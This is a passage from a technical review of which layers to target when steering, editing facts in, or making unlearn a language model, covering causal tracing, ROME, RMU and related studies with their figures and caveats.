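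The other half of the explanation, that steering simply needs a certain number of layers after it, has less support. If it were true, the best layers should leave a similar number in each model. The layer chosen most often in Raj's three 32-layer models leaves 18 after it, but the one chosen most often in Qwen2.5 7B leaves only 9. The capping bands that worked best for Lu and colleagues leave about 8 to 10. An addition made late enough must fail, because only the step that produces the next token can respond to a change after the last layer, but that limit seems to come later than the middle of the network.

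A gradual trade-off between steering too early and too late would also tend to make the effect rise and fall gradually with depth. In Raj's equal-strength experiment, the effect at a depth of 0.42 was more than twice as large as at either neighbouring depth, 0.33 or 0.50. Such a sharp peak seems to fit a specific stage of the computation better than a gradual trade-off, though the experiment measured spillover between behaviours rather than the intended effect.

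Most sweeps can't separate these explanations because they change both the layer where the vector is measured and the layer where it is added. Steering at layer 3 may fail because later layers distort the vector, or because the model has not yet formed the trait at layer 3 and the average difference captures little more than the words. Taking a vector that works at layer 13 and adding it at layer 3 would help distinguish the two. If it worked, the problem would be the vector measured at layer 3.

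### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Models can also recover from steering partway through a response. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. Their vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, each with its own direction. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and boosted a feature for body positions, it wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

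Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% of steered answers its last attempt was better than its first. For the other four models, this second figure was below 1%. Without steering, McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 answers. They counted only explicit restarts, not cases where a model returned to the topic without comment.

The choice of layer affects these results a good deal. The available features for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added them at layer 33 because the recoveries there were clearer. For Gemma 2 27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing the 70B model's layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias, though they fixed the layer before their main ablation experiments. The 3.8% rate therefore reflects favourable conditions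 more than typical ones.

Depth also complicates the comparison between models. Steering at layer 33 left 47 later layers in Llama 3.3 70B, while the other four models had between 10 and 24. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that earlier steering gives a model more computation with which to correct the disturbance. They say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training, and the number of remaining layers is another possible cause of the differences between models. Repeating the experiment at several depths in each model would show how much that number contributes.

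Much of the recovery doesn't depend on detecting the steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings of steered answers. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. The off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a restart, and the ongoing steering seems to have made one less likely.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, answers scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance when they followed the model's own correction, 30.4 when they followed an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 when they followed neither. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from the model actively counteracting the vector.

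A sweep like Raj's can't detect this kind of recovery because it scores the model's choice between two answers. The layer with the largest immediate effect could still be a poor place to steer a long answer.

### Control from a layer is not storage in it

As with activation patching, successful steering at layer 13 shows that a change there can alter the output, but it does not show that layer 13 stores the trait. Every later layer receives the added vector, and any of them may cause the change in the text.

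McKenzie and colleagues used a direction learned from the activations at layer 50, and adding it at layer 33 changed what the model wrote. If one direction works at both depths, its success at either is poor evidence about where the model stores the corresponding concept.

Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. Popp and colleagues used two kinds of vector that were almost at right angles to each other at layers 18–20, yet led to similar style accuracy on the test set (34.5% and 35.0%). This is modest evidence, because both beat the unsteered model by only seven or eight abstracts out of 203. Still, if two nearly unrelated vectors can steer style about equally well, we can't safely call either one the model's representation of an author's style.

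## Does finding where a fact is stored show which layer to edit?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual query. When researchers tested individual facts, they found that a layer that seemed to hold a particular fact was no better a place to edit it than other layers. The best-known editing methods had grown out of the idea of finding the layer that stores the old answer and rewriting it there.

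### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores normal activations to a damaged run. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should answer "Seattle". The method runs the prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer.
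3. In the restoration run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activations at one layer and one token.

The total effect is the fall in the answer's probability from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of the restored activations is

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted).

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after restoration, the indirect effect is 0.40, half of the total effect.

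Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token helped most at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered only up to 1.6. Restoration also worked in the last layers at the prompt's final token, as expected.

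They then restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. The model therefore needs the middle MLPs to get from the subject's name to the answer.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLPs respond to the subject by adding its properties to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies that information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

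### Rank-one editing

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one weight matrix in one layer. An MLP multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a memory that maps a key k to the value Wk.

- The key k\* stands for the subject. It is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
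- The value v\* stands for the new fact. It is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, and ROME finds it by gradient descent. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't become something else entirely.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*].

C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text, so it records which directions are common among other keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk.

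If C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. An edit therefore also changes the values of other subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key.

"Rank one" means the added matrix is a column vector times a row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer.

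Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. After editing, GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it assigned a higher probability to the true answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

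They also tried editing at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits at the 18th layer, close to the tracing peak, carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took this match as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But the tracing and editing results were both averages over many facts, and these averages can peak at similar depths even if a fact whose trace peaks unusually late is no easier to edit in later layers.

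In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts. Their version, MEMIT, spreads the change about equally over several consecutive layers, such as layers 3–8 of the 28-layer GPT-J.

ROME's update needs only a key that identifies the subject and a value that produces the new answer, so the chosen matrix need not have held the old fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

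### Testing the match fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing on individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token. Many traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. (They number layers from 1, so MEMIT's layers 3–8 are their layers 4–9.)

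They then used ROME to edit each fact at eight layers spread from the first to the last, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. Their main measure was

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after editing − before) / (1 − before).

If an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to edit at a layer where its own trace is strong. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted three regressions to predict the rewrite score:

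| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. ROME's average score was above 0.96 at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Editing the last layer has to fail, just as patching the subject's token after the last layer does. The regression errors they report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is what eight layers would produce if the last scored 0 and the other seven scored 0.96. Scores at the other layers varied too little for tracing to predict much.

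Rephrased prompts give a fairer test because success on them varied more. On these prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Even that gain may not help someone choose a layer to edit, because explained variance doesn't show whether edits do better or worse as the tracing effect grows. When Hase and colleagues averaged their three measures of success, edits at most layers did somewhat worse on facts with stronger tracing effects.

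### Making the edit resemble the trace

Perhaps tracing fails to guide editing because it restores a true answer, while a standard edit inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five versions of the editing problem. In one example, the model should complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain".

They applied four methods to each version: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. Both kinds of fine-tuning limited how far any weight could move. The ranges below cover all four methods.

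| Version | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Points added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer from the corrupted run | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 |

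Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has the same goal of restoring the true answer. Even there, the largest gain in explained variance was 3.2 percentage points, for fine-tuning five layers, or about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. The gain was 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and only 0.3 for ROME.

Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, had little effect. Fact Forcing has almost no practical use, and even for this task they found that editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

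The Fact Erasure result is more surprising because tracing added at most 0.3 points, even though knowing where a fact is ought to help with suppressing it.

The main result held with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset or a wider tracing window, and with tracing limited to the subject's last token. It also held when zero ablation of MLP outputs replaced tracing. Among the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance for ROME only from 92.7% to 92.9%. This is evidence against the explanation that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them.

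### What the negative result means

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, not where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with identifying the subject's last token as important, since ROME works better on average there than at other tokens.

One proposed explanation for why edits succeed away from the strongest trace is that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. This resembles the original conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. If that conjecture is right, a fact's trace should be of little use in choosing where to edit it, at least among the middle layers.

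Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that swapping layers changes a model's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which they regard as a difficulty for their own explanation. But an edit can override other layers even if layers aren't interchangeable, because the editor chooses the new value to suit the layer.

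*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) cites later work that supports the negative result. Peter Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis reports the same pattern in more models and evaluations, although this isn't an independent replication. A 2025 study of models trained on synthetic data found that tracing scores also did not predict how badly an edit distorted a model's other representations.

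Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple facts, and their larger model had 6 billion parameters. They warn that the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge, larger models, and other ways of locating or editing facts.

### One layer for every query

If a fact's own trace doesn't identify the best layer to edit, researchers could try every layer for each fact or use the same layer for all of them. Some already use the same layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which studies edits to models' moral judgements, applied ROME at an editing toolkit's default layer without running causal tracing.

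Datta and colleagues tested how much performance is lost by making every edit at the same layer. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B using R-ROME, a variant of ROME designed to be more stable over repeated edits. They tried every layer for every query, then compared the best layer for each query with the single layer that did best on average. They call a fixed layer "golden" if it performs about as well overall as choosing the best layer each time.

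Their main measure, rewrite accuracy, is the share of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly given the correct preceding tokens. The table gives the best fixed layer and its accuracy. A dagger marks cases with no statistically significant difference from choosing the best layer for each query. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
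|---|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | Layer 19, 99.9% † | Layer 10, 96.7% † | Layer 18, 97.6% |
| WikiBio | Layer 19, 82.6% | Layer 13, 99.1% | Layer 13, 85.4% |
| WikiCounterfact | Layer 15, 95.4% | Layer 12, 99.2% † | Layer 13, 94.2% † |
| WikiRecent | Layer 17, 98.9% | Layer 19, 97.9% | Layer 19, 97.9% |
| CounterFact | Layer 18, 98.7% | Layer 4, 99.95% † | Layer 35, 100% † |

Six of the 15 comparisons showed no significant difference. (The paper's text gives the number as five, leaving out Llama 2 on CounterFact.) That doesn't prove the fixed layer was just as good in those six. For Llama 2 on ZSRE, the best layer for each query scored 96.91% and the fixed layer 96.67%. With about 1,000 queries and the reported spread of scores, the data are also compatible with a true gap of nearly one percentage point. To show that the two are practically equal, one would have to choose the largest acceptable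 gap in advance and show that the true gap is probably smaller.

A statistically significant gap may also be too small to matter. The fixed layer can never beat the best layer for each query, so its average will be lower unless it matches the best layer on every query. With enough queries, a test will detect even a trivial shortfall. On CounterFact, the difference for GPT-2 XL was significant although the fixed layer scored 98.7%.

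The gaps were largest on WikiBio, where the new answers are often whole sentences from biographies. Choosing the best layer for each query instead of using the fixed layer would have raised accuracy from 82.6% to 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and from 85.4% to 93.0% in Gemma. Still, the fixed layer did much better than the layer chosen by causal tracing, which scored about 69% in GPT-2 XL and 68% in Gemma.

### Choosing the fixed layer in advance

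In practice, an editor has to choose the layer before seeing the test queries. Datta and colleagues selected the layer using a proxy set, about 10% of each dataset, and tested the choice on the rest. It often differed from the best layer on the test queries, but this usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For Gemma on CounterFact, the proxy set selected layer 8, far from layer 35, but accuracy was 99.4%. The largest loss in rewrite accuracy was for Gemma on ZSRE, where the proxy set selected layer 27 and accuracy was 93.3% instead of 97.6%.

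Choosing the layer on a different dataset lowered rewrite accuracy by a further 1.2 points on average, but some drops were much larger. On WikiBio, Gemma scored 85.2% with the layer selected on WikiBio, 70.5% with the layer selected on ZSRE, and 68.1% with the layer selected on CounterFact.

Datta and colleagues report that golden layers depend on the model but are largely independent of the data. The evidence for this is strongest in GPT-2 XL, where all five golden layers lie between layers 15 and 19. They range from 4 to 19 in Llama 2 and from 13 to 35 in Gemma. Many datasets seem to have a broad range of nearly equivalent layers rather than a single golden one.

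The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. For Gemma on ZSRE, layer 18 was best for the original prompt, layer 40 for a rephrased prompt, and layer 11 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer was best at preserving unrelated answers on all five datasets, probably because editing that layer has very little effect, as in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

### Layer Gradient Analysis

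Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues developed Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which estimates a good fixed layer without making any edits. For each query in the proxy set, it calculates how a small change to a layer's weights would affect the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one. These are two gradients, g for the old answer and g′ for the new. The layer's score is

LGA score = sum over queries of g · g′.

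LGA discards layers with outlying scores and selects the highest-scoring layer that remains. A layer scores highly when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. If g is (3, 1) and g′ is (2, 2), their dot product is 8. If g′ is instead (−1, 3), the dot product is 0, even though both gradients are large.

The next table compares ways of choosing which layer to edit, tested on ZSRE. Each score, from 0 to 100, combines rewrite accuracy, success on rephrased prompts, preservation of unrelated answers and success on questions that require reasoning from the new fact.

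| Layer chosen by | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (average of three layers) | 63.5 | 83.1 | 70.9 |
| Causal tracing | 69.4 | 85.5 | 75.1 |
| LGA | 71.1 | 86.2 | 78.2 |

Causal tracing beat chance in all three models. So a trace averaged over many facts may help pick one layer for all of them, even if a single fact's trace doesn't help pick the layer for that fact. But three random layers are a noisy baseline, and some may be near the end of the network, where edits barely work.

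LGA's advantage over tracing was small for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. In Gemma, choosing the layer with LGA instead of tracing raised rewrite accuracy from 85.8% to 95.4%, but lowered the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 94.2% to 77.4%. Someone who cared most about avoiding side effects would prefer the layer chosen by tracing.

LGA also did worse than other methods in some comparisons. On WikiRecent, SaLEM, an older method that uses only the gradient for the new answer, chose a better layer than LGA for GPT-2 XL with all three editing methods that Datta and colleagues tried. LGA's clearest benefit is that it ran about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

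LGA's mathematical justification is weaker than its results. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by δ has length δ / ‖g′‖, where ‖g′‖ is the length of g′. Datta and colleagues show that a high LGA score keeps this change below a certain length. But for a given δ, its length depends only on g′, so by this argument, the best layer would be the one with the largest g′. When they chose layers that way on WikiBio, it worked much worse than LGA in GPT-2 XL and exactly as well in the other two models. Using the old answer's gradient can evidently help, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

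### How a correct trace can mislead an editor

Tracing can find the layer that stores a fact without finding the right layer to edit. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the MLP at layer 8 adds 3 units of "France" to the residual stream at the last token of "Paris". No other layer contributes an answer, and attention copies the result to the end of the prompt at layer 15. Tracing would correctly identify layer 8.

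To make the model answer "Italy", an editor could change layer 8, but could also make layer 5 or layer 12 add 5 units of "Italy" at the same token. "Italy" would then outweigh "France" by 5 to 3 by layer 15, so the edit would succeed even though layer 8 still supplied "France". ROME would find a suitable value at either layer because it optimises the final answer.

In this picture, a layer is a good place to edit only if later attention still reads the subject's token, because otherwise the change never reaches the answer. The key must also distinguish the subject from similar ones and stay much the same when the wording changes. Both conditions depend more on how the model processes names in general than on which layer supplies a particular fact. This would explain why one layer can work for many queries, and why averaged traces and averaged edits can favour similar depths.

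The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. One test would be to edit layer 12 and then measure what layer 8 contributes. If layer 8 still adds as much "France" as before, the edit has outweighed the old fact without removing it. That may be good enough for correcting an answer, but it is a more serious problem for unlearning, where the aim is often to make the old knowledge hard to recover.

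## Which layers should be changed to make a language model unlearn?

The goal of unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it lacked certain knowledge, such as a person's phone number or a way to make a virus more infectious. Unlike a factual edit, unlearning supplies no new answer to outweigh the old one.

Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Retraining usually costs too much, so researchers adjust the existing model using two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep.

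Knowledge that seems to have gone can return when someone fine-tunes the model, even on other material, or compresses it. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, explain how quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, can undo unlearning. It rounds a weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ).

If compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.52 becomes 0.5. If unlearning has moved that weight to 0.54, it still becomes 0.5, and the change disappears. When this happens to most of the changed weights, the compressed model behaves much like a compressed copy of the original. The layer that gives the best results immediately after unlearning may therefore not give the best results after compression.

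### Representation misdirection

The best-known method that targets a particular depth is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it, along with a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%.

RMU picks one layer and trains the model to produce the same meaningless vector there whenever it reads text from the forget set. The quantity it minimises is

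loss = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖².

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation there, and u is a random vector of length 1. c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strongly the second term keeps the model's other activations from changing. An early version of the method pushed activations from "expert" towards "novice" instead of in a random direction. It found the direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt calling the model an expert at a subject such as bioterrorism from those for a prompt calling it a novice.

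The unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The paper reports that this was enough in practice and saved memory. The three layers were therefore chosen for convenience, and the choice does not imply that the model stores hazardous knowledge in them.

It also found that ordinary Wikipedia text made a better retain set than harmless text on biology or computing. Training the model to preserve its activations on closely related material risked teaching it the hazardous material again.

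Many later experiments apply the loss at layer 7. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) did so while training layers 5 to 7. But that depth isn't a safe default for every model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings of RMU either left Llama 3 8B unaffected or seriously harmed it, and a search with options ranging from layer 3 to layer 17 selected layer 3. Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports one that scored lower than RMU on hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU.

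Success at layer 7 doesn't mean that layers 5 to 7 held the hazardous knowledge. Later layers keep their original weights, but when the input is a hazardous question, they receive a vector unlike their normal inputs. Their MLPs may still contain the facts but not receive the inputs needed to retrieve them.

### Why a fixed push weakens with depth

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU's loss at each layer from 3 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, keeping c at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31.

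The reason seems to be activation length. In the early layers, activations on forget text were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed in length, and the first term of the loss never settled near its minimum.

A simplified case suggests why. Suppose the trained layers can add a vector along u but can't cancel what earlier layers have written, and u is at right angles to the residual stream. They minimise the forget term by adding 6.5 units of u. If the stream has length 3, this turns it by 65 degrees and cuts the forget term from about 51 to 9. If the stream has length 30, it turns by only 12 degrees, and the forget term falls from about 942 to 900. The same growth of the stream that makes late layers look removable would then also make an addition of fixed size too small to matter there.

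Adaptive RMU, the remedy that Dang and colleagues propose, makes the target's length proportional to the original activation's:

target = β × ‖h₀(forget text)‖ × u.

They used β = 5. In the simplified case, the stream would turn by 79 degrees whatever its length.

| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU at layer 7 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
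| Adaptive RMU at layer 7 | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

At layer 7, the adaptive version has little advantage over ordinary RMU. Both bring the model close to guessing, a score below 25% isn't evidence of deeper forgetting, and the adaptive version lowers the MMLU score by 1.8 points more. The adaptive version is more useful at later layers. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, it reduced accuracy by 15.6% on the biology questions and 9.6% on the cybersecurity questions compared with ordinary RMU.

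Raising c in ordinary RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions, but large values also considerably lowered MMLU scores. β still needs tuning by hand. Much of the advantage of early layers in the original sweep, however, came from keeping c fixed while the activations grew with depth. The comparison therefore undermines the conclusion that hazardous knowledge must lie in the first third of the network.

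### Sweeps that favour different depths

Other sweeps, which measured different things, have pointed to a very early layer, late layers, or the layers that score highest on causal tracing.

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of a 26-layer Gemma model to find the best one for unlearning. (They call the model gemma-2b-it when describing this test, but gemma-2-2b-it in their set-up, and only the latter has 26 layers.) At each layer, they steered the model as it ran, using the 10, 50 or 100 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with a collection of cybersecurity texts, and measured how far its accuracy fell on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Steering at layer 3 reduced accuracy the most, and the effect shrank steadily with depth.

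Layer 3 was the earliest layer Wang and colleagues tried, so the true peak could be earlier. A more serious problem is that the sweep measured only forgetting, using accuracy on cybersecurity questions. Breaking the model completely would also lower that accuracy, and changes to early layers affect every layer after them. Wang and colleagues did measure MMLU, truthfulness and maths when they compared finished unlearning methods, but not when they chose the layer.

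Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their entry in an unlearning contest applied adaptive RMU to OLMo-1B, a 16-layer model that the organisers had trained to memorise invented stories, invented personal details and real documents. They tried all 14 sets of three consecutive layers, numbered from 0.

The contest averaged three scores. The task score combined twelve measures of what the model still reproduced from the forget and retain sets, using a harmonic mean, so one complete failure brings it to zero. The second score came from a membership-inference attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data:

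score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|.

AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An attack no better than guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which gives the model a perfect score of 1. An AUC of 0.9 gives 0.2, and so does an AUC of 0.1, because an attacker can also identify the forgotten texts if the model is unusually bad at them. The third score was MMLU accuracy.

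| Layers changed | Task | Membership inference | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 9–11 | 0.574 | 0.471 | 0.264 | 0.437 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

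Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that changing middle layers balances forgetting and retention, but that changing later layers is the best choice overall because it protects much better against membership inference. The task scores give some support to the first claim, but the MMLU scores don't support it because they are close to the 25% expected from guessing, whichever layers are changed.

The second claim depends on how the contest weighted its scores. Without the membership-inference score, layers 5 to 7 would have come first. A good membership-inference score also doesn't guarantee useful unlearning. Plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the forget set, scored 0.912 on membership inference but 0 on the task in the contest's 7-billion-parameter model.

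The sharp dip at layers 10 to 12 is another reason for caution. The sets on either side each share two of those three layers but scored about twice as high on the task, so a single bad run could shift the apparent peak.

Dosajh and Sanghi did not run another sweep for the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. They used layers 24 to 26, which start at the same relative depth of 0.75. They report a final score of 0.376 for this model, although the three scores they list average 0.581. They suggest that hazardous knowledge is easier to unlearn in early layers and facts such as phone numbers in later ones. They may be right, but the results they compare also differ in the model, the version of RMU and the scoring.

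Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, choose layers by causal tracing rather than by trying them all. They measure how much each layer's MLP contributes to a correct answer, then slide a window over the layers to select a group with high effects. They train only the last matrix of each MLP in that group. Their loss pushes activations on the text to be forgotten away from their original values instead of towards a random target, and a second term limits how far they move.

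KUDA also filters each weight change to protect other knowledge. If x is a matrix's input on retained text and ΔW is the change to the matrix, the output stays the same when xΔW = 0. Enforcing this exactly for all retained text could also block the forgetting, so Fang and colleagues let xΔW differ slightly from zero.

They report nearly complete removal on two benchmarks, with general performance falling by 3.1% on one and 1.7% on the other. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't measure how much choosing layers by tracing contributes to the success. There is reason to doubt that it contributes much, because in the 2023 localisation test, tracing hardly predicted where a fact was easiest to edit.

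### Located regions against random ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each neuron, that are the same for every input. The researchers call these value vectors. They used three existing methods to find the 10% of value vectors most relevant to the forget set, and changed only those. For comparison, they changed a random 10% instead.

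The models had to forget a tenth of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Forgetting more usually means retaining less, and a method can look good simply because it was stopped at a convenient moment. Lee and colleagues therefore tracked both forgetting and retention throughout the process and measured the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Value vectors changed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
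|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random selection won in both models. Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE and MemFlex, which normally select other units than value vectors, so the comparison may not show those two at their best. The methods might also have failed only because they looked in the wrong place. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

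1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set only. This is the ideal that unlearning should reproduce.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors and train the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. Across four unlearning methods (including RMU), two models and two measures, none of the 16 comparisons came close to statistical significance, and the different random vectors sometimes did slightly better. With five runs per comparison, the tests could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

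Both sets of vectors were random, so each was spread across all the layers. The experiment therefore compares different vectors at the same depths and does not show whether early layers are better than late ones.

When Lee and colleagues changed only the other vectors, the ones that had learned the forget set didn't change. The model produced the forgotten answers less readily because the changed vectors now counteracted those that had learned them, just as an edit at layer 12 can outweigh a fact supplied by layer 8. They also trained the other vectors to make every MLP's output match the ideal model's, and this worked about as well as training the vectors that had learned the forget set. But they scored the models' outputs straight after unlearning and didn't try to bring the knowledge back.

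### Models built with a known location

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing collection of synthetic personal profiles, and divided them into six groups. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to memorise details such as the people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. Training text about people in a given group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a different 5% for each group. Ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups then formed the forget set, and the other three formed the retain set.

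Because they knew the location, they could score how precisely an unlearning method targets it. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups' share has changed more, or in a more telling way, than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. It is 0.5 for indiscriminate changes and 1 for perfectly targeted ones.

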